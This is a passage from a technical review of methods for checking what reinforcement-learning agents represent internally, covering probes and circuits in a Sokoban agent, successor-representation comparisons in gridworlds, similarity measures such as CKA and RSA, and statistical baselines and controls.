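Taufeeque and colleagues used similar labels but tested their probes on hard levels from a standard collection, arguing that most of the handcrafted levels didn't require long-term planning. Their probes had F1 scores of 0.86 for box pushes and 0.72 for the agent's moves. The box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps in advance. The two projects share an author, so they aren't fully independent, but their agents were trained separately.

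They changed the agent's memory just enough to set the probe's score for a new direction to a chosen value. Across 24,000 cases, this changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases for box pushes and 7.1% for the agent's moves. They also report "best-case" rates of 82.5% and 20.7%, which count a success if any of the three alternative directions works. They added this measure because the agent seemed to resist pushes that would obviously get a box stuck. However, three independent attempts at the average rates would succeed at least once in 87% and 20% of cases, so the higher rates aren't by themselves evidence that the agent resists such pushes.

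The agent also tended to walk in a loop at the start of a level without touching a box, despite the penalty for each step. Six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The loops therefore seem to give the network time to compute. The decoded plan also grew by 2.03 squares per step during loops, compared with 1.37 at matching times outside them. But the plans were less accurate when loops began, so they had more room to improve.

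### From probes to circuits

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later read the same agent's plans directly from its memory, without a probe (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025). The memory has 96 channels, each containing one number per square. The researchers inspected these channels and identified 59 "path channels" that represent future movements of boxes or the agent. For example, a high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

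They tested this classification by erasing what channels carried over from the previous step and letting the network recompute the channels from the current observation. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

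Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour but doesn't cause it, because probes also give weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. Their results support this better for the agent's moves than for box pushes. For moves, editing channels succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the earlier probe. For box pushes, the rates were 86.3 ± 2.1% and 82.5 ± 2.5%. Editing the channels that encode only the next action worked in about 99% of cases, but this is weak evidence of planning because those channels lie just before the output.

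The network builds a plan through the weights between its channels. In the row of four squares, a value in the "box right" channel at square 2 spreads to square 3, where the box would be after the push. Other weights extend paths backwards from the target. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a path and weaken it, which lets an alternative path grow. The researchers forced such negative values to be positive where part of a plan had just faded. This stopped the fading in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves, but only 48.9% in channels for moves within about ten steps.

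When two directions compete at one square, their channels inhibit each other until one wins. The researchers measured how this inhibition developed over training checkpoints with

(self − cross)/(|self| + |cross|),

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" is the average weight between directions. The measure jumped from −1 to +1 by about 19 million steps, which they describe as a rapid transition. But it equals +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, even if they are only 0.001 and −0.001. The jump therefore dates a change of sign. The weights themselves continued to grow long afterwards.

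Four more agents, trained from different random seeds, developed similar channels and path-extending weights, and most showed the same inhibition. But the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they can't explain how the agent switches between boxes or why small, apparently irrelevant changes to a level sometimes alter its plan.

The circuit is also relevant to whether the agent searches, which the 2024 paper defines as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. That paper concluded, with low confidence, that the agent doesn't do this. The later paper shows two paths active at once and a mechanism that selects between them. It calls the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a learned system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning.

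But the selection doesn't follow the reward exactly. The researchers started the memory with two partial paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, although its six extra pushes add 0.6 in step penalties before discounting. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. The agent normally prefers short routes because they connect sooner, not because the path channels store each route's total penalty.

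## What correlations and before-and-after comparisons show

The six cases differ in what the researchers compared with the network and in what else they tested:

| Case | Target | Measure | Untrained baseline | Intervention | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features from pixels | Exact SR of a policy | Spearman correlation, decoder error | Yes, for the correlations | None | Training moved the features closer to the SR when the agent saw the whole grid |
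| Laplacian eigenvectors | Exact eigenvectors | Cosine similarity for each output | A rival loss instead | None | Training reaches the known minimum of its loss |
| Belief states | Exact belief | Regression R², mutual information, translation error | Yes | Exact statistics written into the memory, with partial success | Learning from reward adds information about the belief to what a random network already has |
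| Spatial codes | Grid cells in rats, no exact target | Gridness score | Shuffled maps instead | Goal code replaced, grid-like units silenced | The agent relies on a code for location, which need not be hexagonal |
| TD quantities in Llama | TD errors and values of reference learners | Correlation of the best feature, CKA | None | Features switched off | Llama's behaviour depends on features that correlate with TD errors |
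| Plans in Sokoban | The agent's own later moves | Macro F1 of linear probes | Raw observation instead | Direction vectors added to the memory | The agent's route depends on the moves encoded in its memory |

None of the six cases combines an exact target, an untrained baseline and a fully successful intervention, though Mikulik and colleagues' work on beliefs comes close.

Several of these claims are based on a single number, such as a correlation of 0.33 or an R² of 0.61. To interpret such a number, readers need to know what the measure ignores and what other networks would have scored.

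### Seven measures

Three of the common measures compare two lists of equal length, such as a row of the SR and a list of similarities between one cell's activations and every other cell's. The cosine similarity of lists a and b is

Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² · Σbᵢ²).

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the overall scale of each list, but adding a constant to every entry changes it. Pearson's correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean, so added constants don't affect it either. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's correlation between the ranks, with tied entries sharing their average rank, so it also doesn't depend on the sizes of the gaps between entries.

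Two measures use a decoder. Regression R² is the share of the target's variance that a linear formula recovers from the activations. It stays the same under any invertible linear change to the activations, and adding unrelated units doesn't lower it on the data used for fitting. Decoder error is usually the mean squared difference between the decoder's output and the target. It has no fixed scale, so to interpret it, readers need to know the error from always guessing the average row. For the random walk in the three-cell corridor at γ = 0.5, this baseline error is 0.27.

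The other two measures compare tables with different numbers of columns. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of states in the activations, makes the same list for the target, and correlates the lists. With a Spearman correlation, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes, RSA is sensitive only to the order of the distances. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, is

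‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y are the two tables after subtracting each column's mean, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one number changes neither RSA nor CKA.

### A wall that the code leaves out

Suppose a network has one unit, whose activation is the cell's number (1, 2 or 3). This code contains only distance along the corridor. If the similarity of two cells is 2 minus the distance between them, the similarities are (2, 1, 0) for cell 1, (1, 2, 1) for cell 2 and (0, 1, 2) for cell 3. The values in each list have the same rank order as those in the corresponding row of the SR, so the Spearman correlation is 1 for every row.

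With the glass wall between cells 2 and 3 again, the SR rows become (1.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 1.5, 0) and (0, 0, 2), but the code doesn't change. For cell 2, the ranks are 1.5, 3 and 1.5 in the code and 2, 3 and 1 in the SR, which gives a correlation of 0.87. The correlations for the three rows are 1, 0.87 and 0.87, even though the code still places cells 1 and 3 equally close to cell 2 and the agent can never get from cell 2 to cell 3.

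The other measures react to the wall by very different amounts:

| Measure | Open corridor | With the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, average over rows | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Pearson, average over rows | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Spearman, average over rows | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Linear regression R² | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| RSA (Spearman) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Error of a flexible decoder fitted to all cells | 0 | 0 |

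RSA falls the most, but this doesn't show that it is the best measure, because three cells form only three pairs. Without ties, a Spearman correlation over three pairs can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, give the spacing of possible values for m pairs as 12/(m(m² − 1)), which is 0.5 here. With five states, which form ten pairs, the spacing is about 0.01. The decoder's score doesn't change at all, because the decoder can learn a separate output for each of the three activations.

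An average Spearman correlation of 0.91 in the walled corridor would not be evidence that a network had learned anything about the wall. The score is informative only when compared with the distance code's score. Experimenters should therefore also score rival codes, in layouts where the codes' predictions differ. The open corridor doesn't work for this because both codes give the same order there.

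The same applies to Chua and colleagues, who report correlations only for agents. Correlating straight-line distance with the SR of Center-Wall would need no training and would show how much of the 0.33 a code that ignores the wall can reach. Walking distance around the wall is harder to distinguish from the SR. The two can differ when the policy favours one direction, because the expected visits from A to B then differ from those from B to A, while the distance is the same both ways. If the agent in the open corridor always moves right, the distance code's Spearman correlations fall to 0.87, 0.5 and 0.87.

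### How the measures disagree

Suppose a layer has one on-off unit for cell 1, one for cell 3 and 100 identical units for cell 2. In the open corridor, a linear decoder still recovers the SR exactly, so R² is 1. But the extra units put cell 2 much farther from both end cells than the end cells are from each other. In the SR, the end cells are the farthest apart, so RSA gives −1. CKA is 0.35, compared with 0.90 when each cell has one unit.

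*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that near-perfect linear CKA implies a high score for ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large weights), but that a high ridge score need not imply high CKA. A high R² and a low CKA can therefore both be correct when a layer is compared with an exact target such as the SR. In that case, the SR is present in the layer, but most of the layer's variance lies elsewhere. Redundant features also increase the disagreement between RSA and CKA.

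CKA also can't distinguish an opposite arrangement from a weak match, because it is never negative. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) makes this point about brain recordings. In its data, though, CKA and a Pearson version of RSA correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. CKA raised the scores of some regions and lowered those of others because it favours the dominant directions of activity.

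Khaous and Wisniewski recount an earlier finding that similarity measures can hide the effect of training if they ignore every invertible linear change. Such measures treat directions with high and low variance alike, which makes trained and untrained networks look similar. They also cite work showing that researchers can give CKA arbitrary values without materially changing what a network computes.

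None of these measures uses the weights after the layer. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA, like CKA, depends only on the representations. Two agents with the same hidden layer and opposite output weights would get the same score against the SR, even if one walked to the goal and the other away from it.

### The choice of states

Researchers rarely have a known answer against which to test these measures, but Khaous and Wisniewski found one in speech. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract give each vowel a position on a plane, and signal processing can recover these resonances from a recording without using the networks being tested. Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations, including trained networks, untrained networks and simple acoustic features, with this plane in 15 languages.

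RSA, CKA and Procrustes (a measure based on the best rotation of one table onto the other) ranked all 27 representations in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Much of this agreement came from the large gap between trained and untrained networks. Without the controls, the correlations across the remaining 16 representations were 0.78 to 0.91.

Which vowels were used had a larger effect. In English, pre-trained networks were ahead of simple acoustic features by 0.0545, but two analysts who each picked five vowels at random would have reported leads that differed by 0.146 on average. The number of vowels made no measurable difference.

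Merging vowels also affected how the representations compared. When the researchers merged 28 English categories into 12, the scores of the six weakest representations rose by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by 0.03. A strong network's lead over its untrained counterparts shrank from 0.317 to 0.224.

These sizes apply to vowels and may differ in a maze, but a gridworld experimenter makes the same kinds of choices. A state can be a cell or a cell plus a heading, and the comparison can include or leave out the goal, the cells the agent never reaches and the cells next to a wall. In the walled corridor, an experimenter who left out cell 3 would find no difference between the distance code and the SR. A gridworld study can list its states in one line, and the experimenter can try several reasonable lists without further training.

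### Unrelated networks can score above zero

A score of 0 seems the natural value for two unrelated tables, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures don't behave that way. If X and Y are independent noise with n rows and with d_x and d_y columns, each with variance 1, the sum of their squared covariances averages

d_x·d_y/(n − 1).

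CKA is built from this sum, so its baseline grows with the number of units and shrinks with the number of states. The baseline is high in gridworlds because they have few states and networks have many units. For two tables of independent noise with 100 rows each, one with 256 columns and the other with 100, CKA would average about 0.6. A real SR has most of its variance in fewer directions, which changes the baseline, so experimenters have to estimate it for their own data.

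They can do so by shuffling. Keep the activations fixed, randomly reassign the rows of the target to states, and compute the score again. After K shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one)/(K + 1).

A Spearman correlation between two lists of distances averages zero over all such shuffles, so RSA doesn't have CKA's problem of a nonzero average. But the pairs of states aren't independent, because each state appears in many pairs. The usual formula for a correlation's significance would therefore overstate it, and shuffling whole states avoids that.

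Searching for the best match also raises scores. If researchers compare M layers and report the highest score, the expected maximum can exceed the average by an amount that grows roughly with √(log M), even when the networks are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by repeating the whole search on every shuffle of the data and comparing the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. The same correction would suit the search for Llama's best TD feature if the shuffles kept the order of moves within an episode. Khaous and Wisniewski measured the effect on vowels and found that it accounted for 46% of the reported margin, because a network with many layers had more chances to score well than the acoustic features, which had only one.

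Gröger and colleagues found that much of the reported convergence between large networks disappeared after they applied their corrections, although networks still represented the same inputs as close neighbours.

In a maze, however, a small p-value is very weak evidence that the agent has learned the maze's structure. The test assumes that, without a relationship, every assignment of rows to states is equally likely. But shuffling the rows destroys the similarity between neighbouring cells, so almost any code that varies smoothly with position will beat the shuffled versions. In a large maze, even the wall-blind distance code would pass easily. The test can rule out an unrelated code, but comparison with the rival codes is needed to rule out one that is related for the wrong reason.

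### What random weights already give

Untrained networks are a more demanding baseline than shuffled labels. In the vowel study, the median RSA score was 0.90 for pre-trained networks and 0.50 for networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found responses to social scenes in a dead fish. It runs 300 film-review sentences through the language model BERT with all its weights randomised. Some directions of activity still correlate (p < 0.05) with whether a review is positive, and a simple probe predicts this better than chance.

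The paper acknowledges that correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations. It considers the harder problem to be effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. The partial-view correlation in Chua and colleagues' agent is close to this case, because three-quarters of it was present before training.

How much structure appears in the activations of a network with random weights depends on the network's inputs. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained agents to pick up objects with a simulated robot arm. Some agents received camera images, and others received short codes from a separate network already trained to compress and clean such images. The researchers projected each agent's hidden activations onto three dimensions and coloured the points by reward.

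In both the agents trained on codes and those trained on images, states with similar rewards were represented close together. An untrained network that received codes showed a similar level of structure with each of four ways of drawing its random weights, but an untrained network that received images did not. A before-and-after comparison would therefore suggest that training organised the states only in the agent that received images, even though the states were organised in both trained agents. The structure was judged by eye, and the two networks also had different architectures, so the input may not be the only cause of the difference.

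An initial network may also be a poor baseline because training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives that isolate different causes:

- Resetting one block of a network while keeping the rest tests whether that block matters.
- Rotating a layer's activations at random leaves linear probes, RSA and CKA unchanged but mixes the individual units, so it tests claims about single units.
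- Partly trained checkpoints show when the structure appeared, as they did for the Sokoban agent.

### A target that moves during training

The successor representation (SR) depends on the policy, and training changes the policy. Lee (2021), in *Tuning the Weights*, tracked this effect in a corridor of up to 100 cells with the reward at the right-hand end. The agents learned an SR while their actions became less random. At first, the expected visits to the 50th cell were about the same from equal distances on either side. Later they were higher from the left, because an agent that heads right rarely reaches the cell from positions to its right.

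How soon the patterns became lopsided depended on the initial weights. They were lopsided by the 50th episode in agents that started with small random weights, but still symmetrical at the 100th in agents that started with zeros or an identity matrix. So two agents at the same stage of training can have different SRs for reasons unrelated to how well a hidden layer represents them.

The three-cell corridor shows how this affects a before-and-after score. Imagine a network that always matches its own SR perfectly, before training as a random walker and after training as an agent that always moves right. The average Spearman correlations over the three rows are:

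| Features | SR of the random walk | SR of always moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0.74 |
| After training | 0.74 | 1 |

This perfect network seems to get worse if it is always scored against the random walk, and seems to improve by 0.26 if it is always scored against the final policy. Its score doesn't change if it is scored against its own policy each time. A network whose features stayed frozen at the random-walk SR would also seem to get worse if the experimenter updated the target. Reporting all four scores would remove the ambiguity and requires only one additional matrix.

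### Counting training runs

A claim about training predicts what would happen if someone trained the agent again, so the sample size is the number of training runs, usually identified by their random seeds. Positions within one trained network are not independent samples. They share one set of weights, and neighbouring positions have nearly the same SR rows and similar inputs, so their correlations tend to rise and fall together. A different seed could shift all of them at once. If the correlations at 100 positions have a standard deviation of 0.10, treating the positions as independent gives a standard error of 0.10/√100 = 0.01, which makes an improvement of 0.07 look like seven standard errors. That standard deviation only measures how much one network's match to the SR varies across the maze.

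The before and after scores of a seed also belong together, because the trained network grew out of that particular set of initial weights. Take five invented runs:

| Seed | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

The averages are 0.24 and 0.31. The difference of 0.07 has a standard error of 0.06 when the values are treated as two unrelated groups, but less than 0.005 when they are treated as pairs. Publishing only the two groups' averages and standard deviations would hide this very consistent effect. It could also hide an inconsistent one, in which two seeds improved greatly and three got worse.

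A permutation test also works for pairs. If training had no effect, each pair's difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the experimenter can flip the signs in every possible way and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Five seeds allow 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06. With six seeds it is about 0.03. Chua and colleagues ran five seeds, so this test could not have given a p-value below 0.05 however large the improvement was. A t-test can give a smaller p-value from five runs, but it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution.

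### Controls that the two endpoints lack

Even a reliable improvement doesn't show which part of training caused it. To find out, researchers can train more copies of the network with one part left out.

One control is to record an agent's experience, shuffle the rewards among the moves, and train a copy of the agent on the result. The copy sees the same cells in the same order and makes the same number of updates, but the reward no longer depends on where the agent is. If the copy's match with the successor representation rises as much as the original agent's did, learning the reward's location did not cause the rise.

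Another control is to shuffle the transitions by pairing each state with a next state drawn from elsewhere in the recording. This preserves how often each cell appears but removes the information about which cells are neighbours. If the agent visits the three cells of the corridor equally often, every row of T becomes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so cells 2 and 3 are equally likely to follow cell 1. At γ = 0.5, the first row of the SR changes from (1.467, 0.4, 0.133) to (1.333, 0.333, 0.333). A network trained on this data may still represent cell 2 as closer to cell 1 than cell 3 is, but that structure would have to come from the inputs or the architecture rather than the order of events.

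Training the same architecture on a different objective tests whether the objective matters. The reconstruction agent in the successor-feature experiments was a partial test. Its score stayed flat in the full view, which suggests that exposure to the images wasn't enough to raise it, but its policy differed as well as its objective. Training every network on the same recording, and scoring each against the SR of the policy that generated the recording, would remove that difference in policy.

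### Decoders that compute the target

Using a decoder adds another problem, because the decoder also learns. In a fixed maze, the SR row is a function of the agent's position. A flexible decoder that receives a cell's coordinates can learn this function from examples, including the effect of the wall, and output the SR with little error. The network then supplies only the position, and the knowledge of where the agent can go is in the decoder's weights. The same can happen with beliefs. If a recurrent network's memory holds all past observations, a decoder with enough capacity can learn to apply Bayes' rule to them.

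Leaving some cells out of the decoder's training only partly guards against memorising, because SR rows usually change gradually between neighbouring cells and a decoder can fill in a missing cell's row from those around it. Leaving out whole mazes is a stronger test, because if the walls are in new places and the decoder receives only the layer's activations, it can't rely on a stored layout.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed another safeguard, the control task, for probes of language models. In a gridworld version, the experimenter keeps the same activations and decoder but randomly assigns the SR rows to the wrong cells. No agent could have learned this assignment, so any success on it measures what the decoder can memorise. The useful measure is the gap between the real and control scores.

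A linear probe on one on-off unit per cell can fit any table, so its R² is 1 on both tasks and the gap between the two scores is zero. In the open corridor, a linear probe on a single unit that contains the cell's number scores 0.74 on the real SR but 0.38 if the rows for cells 1 and 2 are swapped. The 0.74 is better evidence of structure in the activations than the 1, because the single-unit probe can fit far fewer tables.

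However, that unit is the distance code that ignores walls, and it does better on the real task than on the control task even though it contains nothing about transitions. A control task can show that a decoder is flexible enough to fit anything, but it can't distinguish the SR from a rival code that resembles it, so comparisons with rival codes are still necessary. It also doesn't test whether the network uses the information the decoder finds.

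### Comparing weights with the transition matrix

A few networks allow a much more direct comparison. In *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation*, Fang and colleagues built a recurrent network with one neuron per state. Each neuron receives an on-off input φ that signals whether the animal is in its state, and a matrix J of weights connects the neurons. The activity x follows

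x ← φ + γJx,

and it settles at (I − γJ)^-1 φ. If J equals the transition matrix T, apart from a swap of rows and columns, this is exactly the SR row for the current state.

Each pass through the weights adds the expected visits one step further ahead, just as each term of the series for M does.

Because neuron 2 stands for cell 2 by construction, an experimenter can subtract T from J entry by entry, without a decoder, a correlation or any matching of units to states. In this network γ is a gain applied to all neurons, separate from the weights, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 should change the activity for cell 1 to (4.357, 3.103, 2.539) without further learning. Fang and colleagues tested such a change in a simulated walk. The network learned with a small gain and, after a switch to a larger one, accurately produced the SR for the larger γ. Learning with a high gain was less successful because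 the linear network's activity became unstable above a gain of about 0.6.

Comparing weights can also distinguish mechanisms that produce similar activity. Fang and colleagues tried dividing each row of transition counts by its largest entry instead of its sum, along with one overall scaling factor. After enough experience, the activity looked quite similar to the SR. In the open corridor, the two methods give the same matrix when the overall factor is ½, because every row of T has two entries of ½. With the wall between cells 2 and 3, the weight from cell 3 to itself is 1 in T but ½ in the alternative, so the activity of neuron 3 is 2 in the network using T and 1.33 in the other. A Spearman correlation for that row would still be 1 for both networks.

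This advantage depends on the on-off inputs. When the inputs for different states overlap, the network learns successor features, and there is no single correct matrix to compare it with. For overlapping inputs, Fang and colleagues measured the TD loss (the inconsistency between successive predictions) and compared place fields in the model with those recorded from tufted titmice, birds that store food.

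Reviewers of Fang and colleagues' paper asked what a good or bad score on these measures would be, so the researchers added two reference points. To find the best score one could expect, they compared random halves of the bird data with each other and got a divergence of 0.12 bits, far below any model's. For a bad model, they drew random weights from the distribution of weights in a trained feedforward network. Unlike using a newly initialised network, this controls for the size of the weights.

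The random network had a much higher TD loss than the trained ones, but its place fields matched the birds' about as well as the trained feedforward network's did. Fang and colleagues concluded that the feedforward network's place-like qualities probably came mostly from its inputs. The recurrent network matched the data better than either of these networks.

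## How far a gridworld check carries

Researchers who find that a layer matches the SR of a 10 × 10 maze are rarely interested in the maze itself. They want to know whether agents trained in the same way learn how their environment works, including in places where nobody can compute the answer. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The exact quantity is one that the agent has a reason to learn.
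2. The activations match that quantity, and not just something similar to it.
3. Training produced the match.
4. The agent's behaviour depends on it.
5. The same training produces the same structure in larger environments.

When an agent's internal representation matches the exact solution, comparisons with other possible encodings can test whether the match is specific to that solution. Comparisons with untrained networks can test whether the match is learned, and interventions can test whether the agent uses the representation. These checks can't show that the experimenter chose the right target, or that the result holds outside the gridworld.

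### A target that training moved away from

Every environment has several exact solutions. Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, compared a network with the bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave:

d(s, s′) = maxₐ ( c_R·|R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c_T·K(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) )

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s, a) is the distribution over next states, and c_R and c_T are constants. K is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If transitions are deterministic, K is the distance d between the two next states.

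Suppose the agent in the three-cell corridor can go left or right and earns 1 for every step it spends in cell 3. With γ = 0.5 and both constants equal to ½, three exact targets give these distances:

| Target | Cells 1 and 2 | Cells 2 and 3 | Cells 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR of the random walk | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.89 |
| Bisimulation metric | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Largest difference in optimal action values | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

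The successor representation (SR) ignores reward and places cell 2 equally far from both ends. The bisimulation metric places it twice as far from the rewarded cell as from the other end. A network whose internal distances matched the bisimulation metric perfectly would have a Pearson correlation of only 0.76 with the SR distances, although both targets are exact.

Albers and colleagues argue that an agent should ideally learn the bisimulation metric, because it keeps only the distinctions needed to predict the next reward and state. They trained Q-learning networks in a 3 × 3 gridworld with a goal in the centre, where the agent could move forward or rotate. Its observation also included an irrelevant feature that took one of five values at random, so every state appeared in five versions that an ideal network would treat as identical.

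During training, the researchers correlated the distances between hidden activations with the bisimulation metric, and separately with the differences in optimal action values. The correlation with the metric rose at first, then fell as the agent approached the optimal policy, while the correlation with action values climbed to nearly 1. The network did not learn the metric exactly in any of their experiments.

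This makes sense because the loss penalises only errors in action values, so nothing in training required the good representation that the theory described. For the same reason, an agent that learns only from reward may not learn the SR. Albers and colleagues could see the problem because they also scored a rival target and measured throughout training. Comparing only the first and last networks would have missed the rise and fall.

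The match also depended on choices unrelated to the task. Distances between the raw inputs correlated with the metric at 0.251 when the irrelevant feature ran from 0 to 1, but at only 0.015 when it ran from 0 to 4. For large hidden layers, the highest match during training was also greatest with the 0-to-1 encoding and lowest with the 0-to-4 encoding. Smaller layers ended up closer to the action values than larger ones because they had too few units to keep the other distinctions.

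### Better matches and better behaviour

To test whether a closer match would help, Albers and colleagues added a loss that pushed the distances in the hidden layer towards the metric. In a network with 10 hidden units, the final correlation was 0.98 with this loss and 0.11 without it. Networks trained with the loss tended to choose the best action more often when the irrelevant feature took values outside its training range. The advantage disappeared for very large ranges, and large networks benefited less, because the researchers phased out the extra loss before training ended.

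The experimenters then changed how actions moved the agent, froze the hidden layer and retrained only the output. The extra loss reduced the error in the new action values for all but very small networks. This is good evidence that the structure can be useful, but it doesn't show that ordinary agents use the partial match they develop, because the stronger match here came from the extra loss.

Even when a target is closely tied to behaviour, the network that matches it best may not behave best. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, measured both in a 3 × 4 gridworld with one blocked cell and two exits, worth +1 and −1. The agent pays a fixed cost per step and sometimes slips sideways. The researchers tested four methods on 620 combinations of step cost and slipping. They compared the predicted action values with the exact optimal ones, and counted how often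 each method chose the optimal action:

| Method | What varied in training | Mean error in action values | Optimal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features (RSF) | Step cost and slipping | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| USFA, an earlier method | Step cost and slipping | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| RSF, reward only | Step cost | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| RSF, dynamics only | Slipping | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The method with the largest error was second best at choosing actions. Nikulski and colleagues explain that wrong values don't necessarily change which action has the highest value. Suppose two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.5. Estimates of 1.6 and 1.1 are wrong by 0.6 but lead to the right choice, whereas estimates of 0.7 and 0.8 are wrong by only 0.3 but lead to the wrong one. An agent that has seen only one step cost probably makes errors like those in the first pair, because a wrong cost shifts all four actions'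 values in the same direction.

The lead of 4.5 percentage points in accuracy over the reward-only version is small. The agent must choose an action in nine cells of this grid, so each cell accounts for about 11 points, and the lead is less than half a cell on average. But the reward-only version has clearly lower error. An agent picks its action directly from its action values, whereas it must combine the SR with reward weights before it can use the SR to choose. Ranking agents by their correlation with the SR is therefore an even less reliable guide to how well they act.

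### What a small maze leaves out

An agent in a small maze has plenty of time to learn each row of the SR. The gridworlds that Chua and colleagues used have at most 400 combinations of cell and heading, and the agents visited each one at least 2,500 times per task on average. With this much experience, a network can learn each state's row separately, but in a large environment it has to generalise to states it has never seen.

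*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) shows how incomplete experience affects forward-backward representations, which, like successor features, predict future visits, but for many policies at once. When Jeen trained them on fixed datasets from a maze, the predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller and less varied, although the resulting agents collected little reward. In another experiment, he deleted every leftward action from a dataset. The standard method then reached neither of two goals because it overestimated the value of actions it had no data on, while a version that lowered those values reached both.

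This failure would not show up in a gridworld where the agent has tried every action in every state. That limitation comes more from the usual experiment than from gridworlds themselves, because an experimenter can delete actions from the data, as Jeen did, and still compute the exact SR of the full maze.

Gridworld images are also unusual because so little changes from one to the next. Chua and colleagues note that their reconstruction agent did badly with the full view of the Minigrid mazes but not in a four-room 3D maze, where the whole image changes as the agent moves. The way the experimenter draws the maze can therefore affect which method appears to have learned the structure. The layout matters too, since a code for plain distance can match the SR when there are no walls.

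Chua and colleagues also trained agents in the 3D maze and in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent controls the joints of a simulated body. But they computed correlations with the SR only in the gridworlds, which they chose partly because the transitions there are easy to quantify. For the 3D maze they provide a map of the learned features coloured by location, and for MuJoCo they report only rewards. Their discussion still concludes that the method "effectively captures environmental transition dynamics", without limiting the claim to gridworlds. High rewards in the larger environments can't support this claim, because an agent can earn them without representing the transitions.

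### Value networks in continuous control

In larger environments, researchers have compared networks with the known value of states instead of the SR. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) studied agents that controlled simulated bodies in MuJoCo. These agents learn with policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. A second network predicts the value of each state, and the method subtracts this prediction from the return to make the updates less noisy.

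Each value network is trained to predict its own previous prediction plus a correction estimated from recent experience. On new data, the networks predicted this target well but missed the true values by about 50%. Someone looking only at the training loss would have wrongly concluded that the networks had learned the true values.

Ilyas and colleagues also fitted a more accurate value function to returns from five million state-action pairs, about 2,400 times as many as an agent uses for one update. This function reduced the noise in the updates far more than the ordinary value network did. Even so, agents with no value network earned almost ten times less reward than agents with the ordinary one. Accuracy still seems to matter. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) describes the same difficulty in fitting returns and reports that a better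 fit led to better policies.

These experiments show that a network can reach a low loss and help an agent learn while representing the intended quantity poorly. Chua and colleagues' method also relies on a loss that uses the network's own predictions as targets, so its success in MuJoCo is weak evidence about what its features represent. Nobody trained the same agents in both a gridworld and MuJoCo, so the experiments don't show that a network that matches exact values in a gridworld would stop matching them in MuJoCo.

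### Why failure is more informative than success

The main argument for gridworlds is that finding such failures in them takes little computation. Ilyas and colleagues needed millions of samples for an approximate answer, while inverting one matrix gives the exact successor representation of a maze. Without exact eigenvectors for comparison, researchers might have mistaken the rotated outputs of the original graph drawing objective for a complete success.

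An experimenter can also design a gridworld to separate rival explanations. In the corridor, the distances from the bisimulation metric and from the action values have a Pearson correlation of 0.996, so no realistic experiment there could show which of the two a network had learned. But suppose one cell gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, while another gives no reward on the first step and a reward of 1 on the second. At γ = 0.5, every action in either cell has a value of 0.5, but the distance between the cells under the bisimulation metric is 0.5 because their rewards arrive at different times. A network that represents the two cells identically can't have learned the metric.

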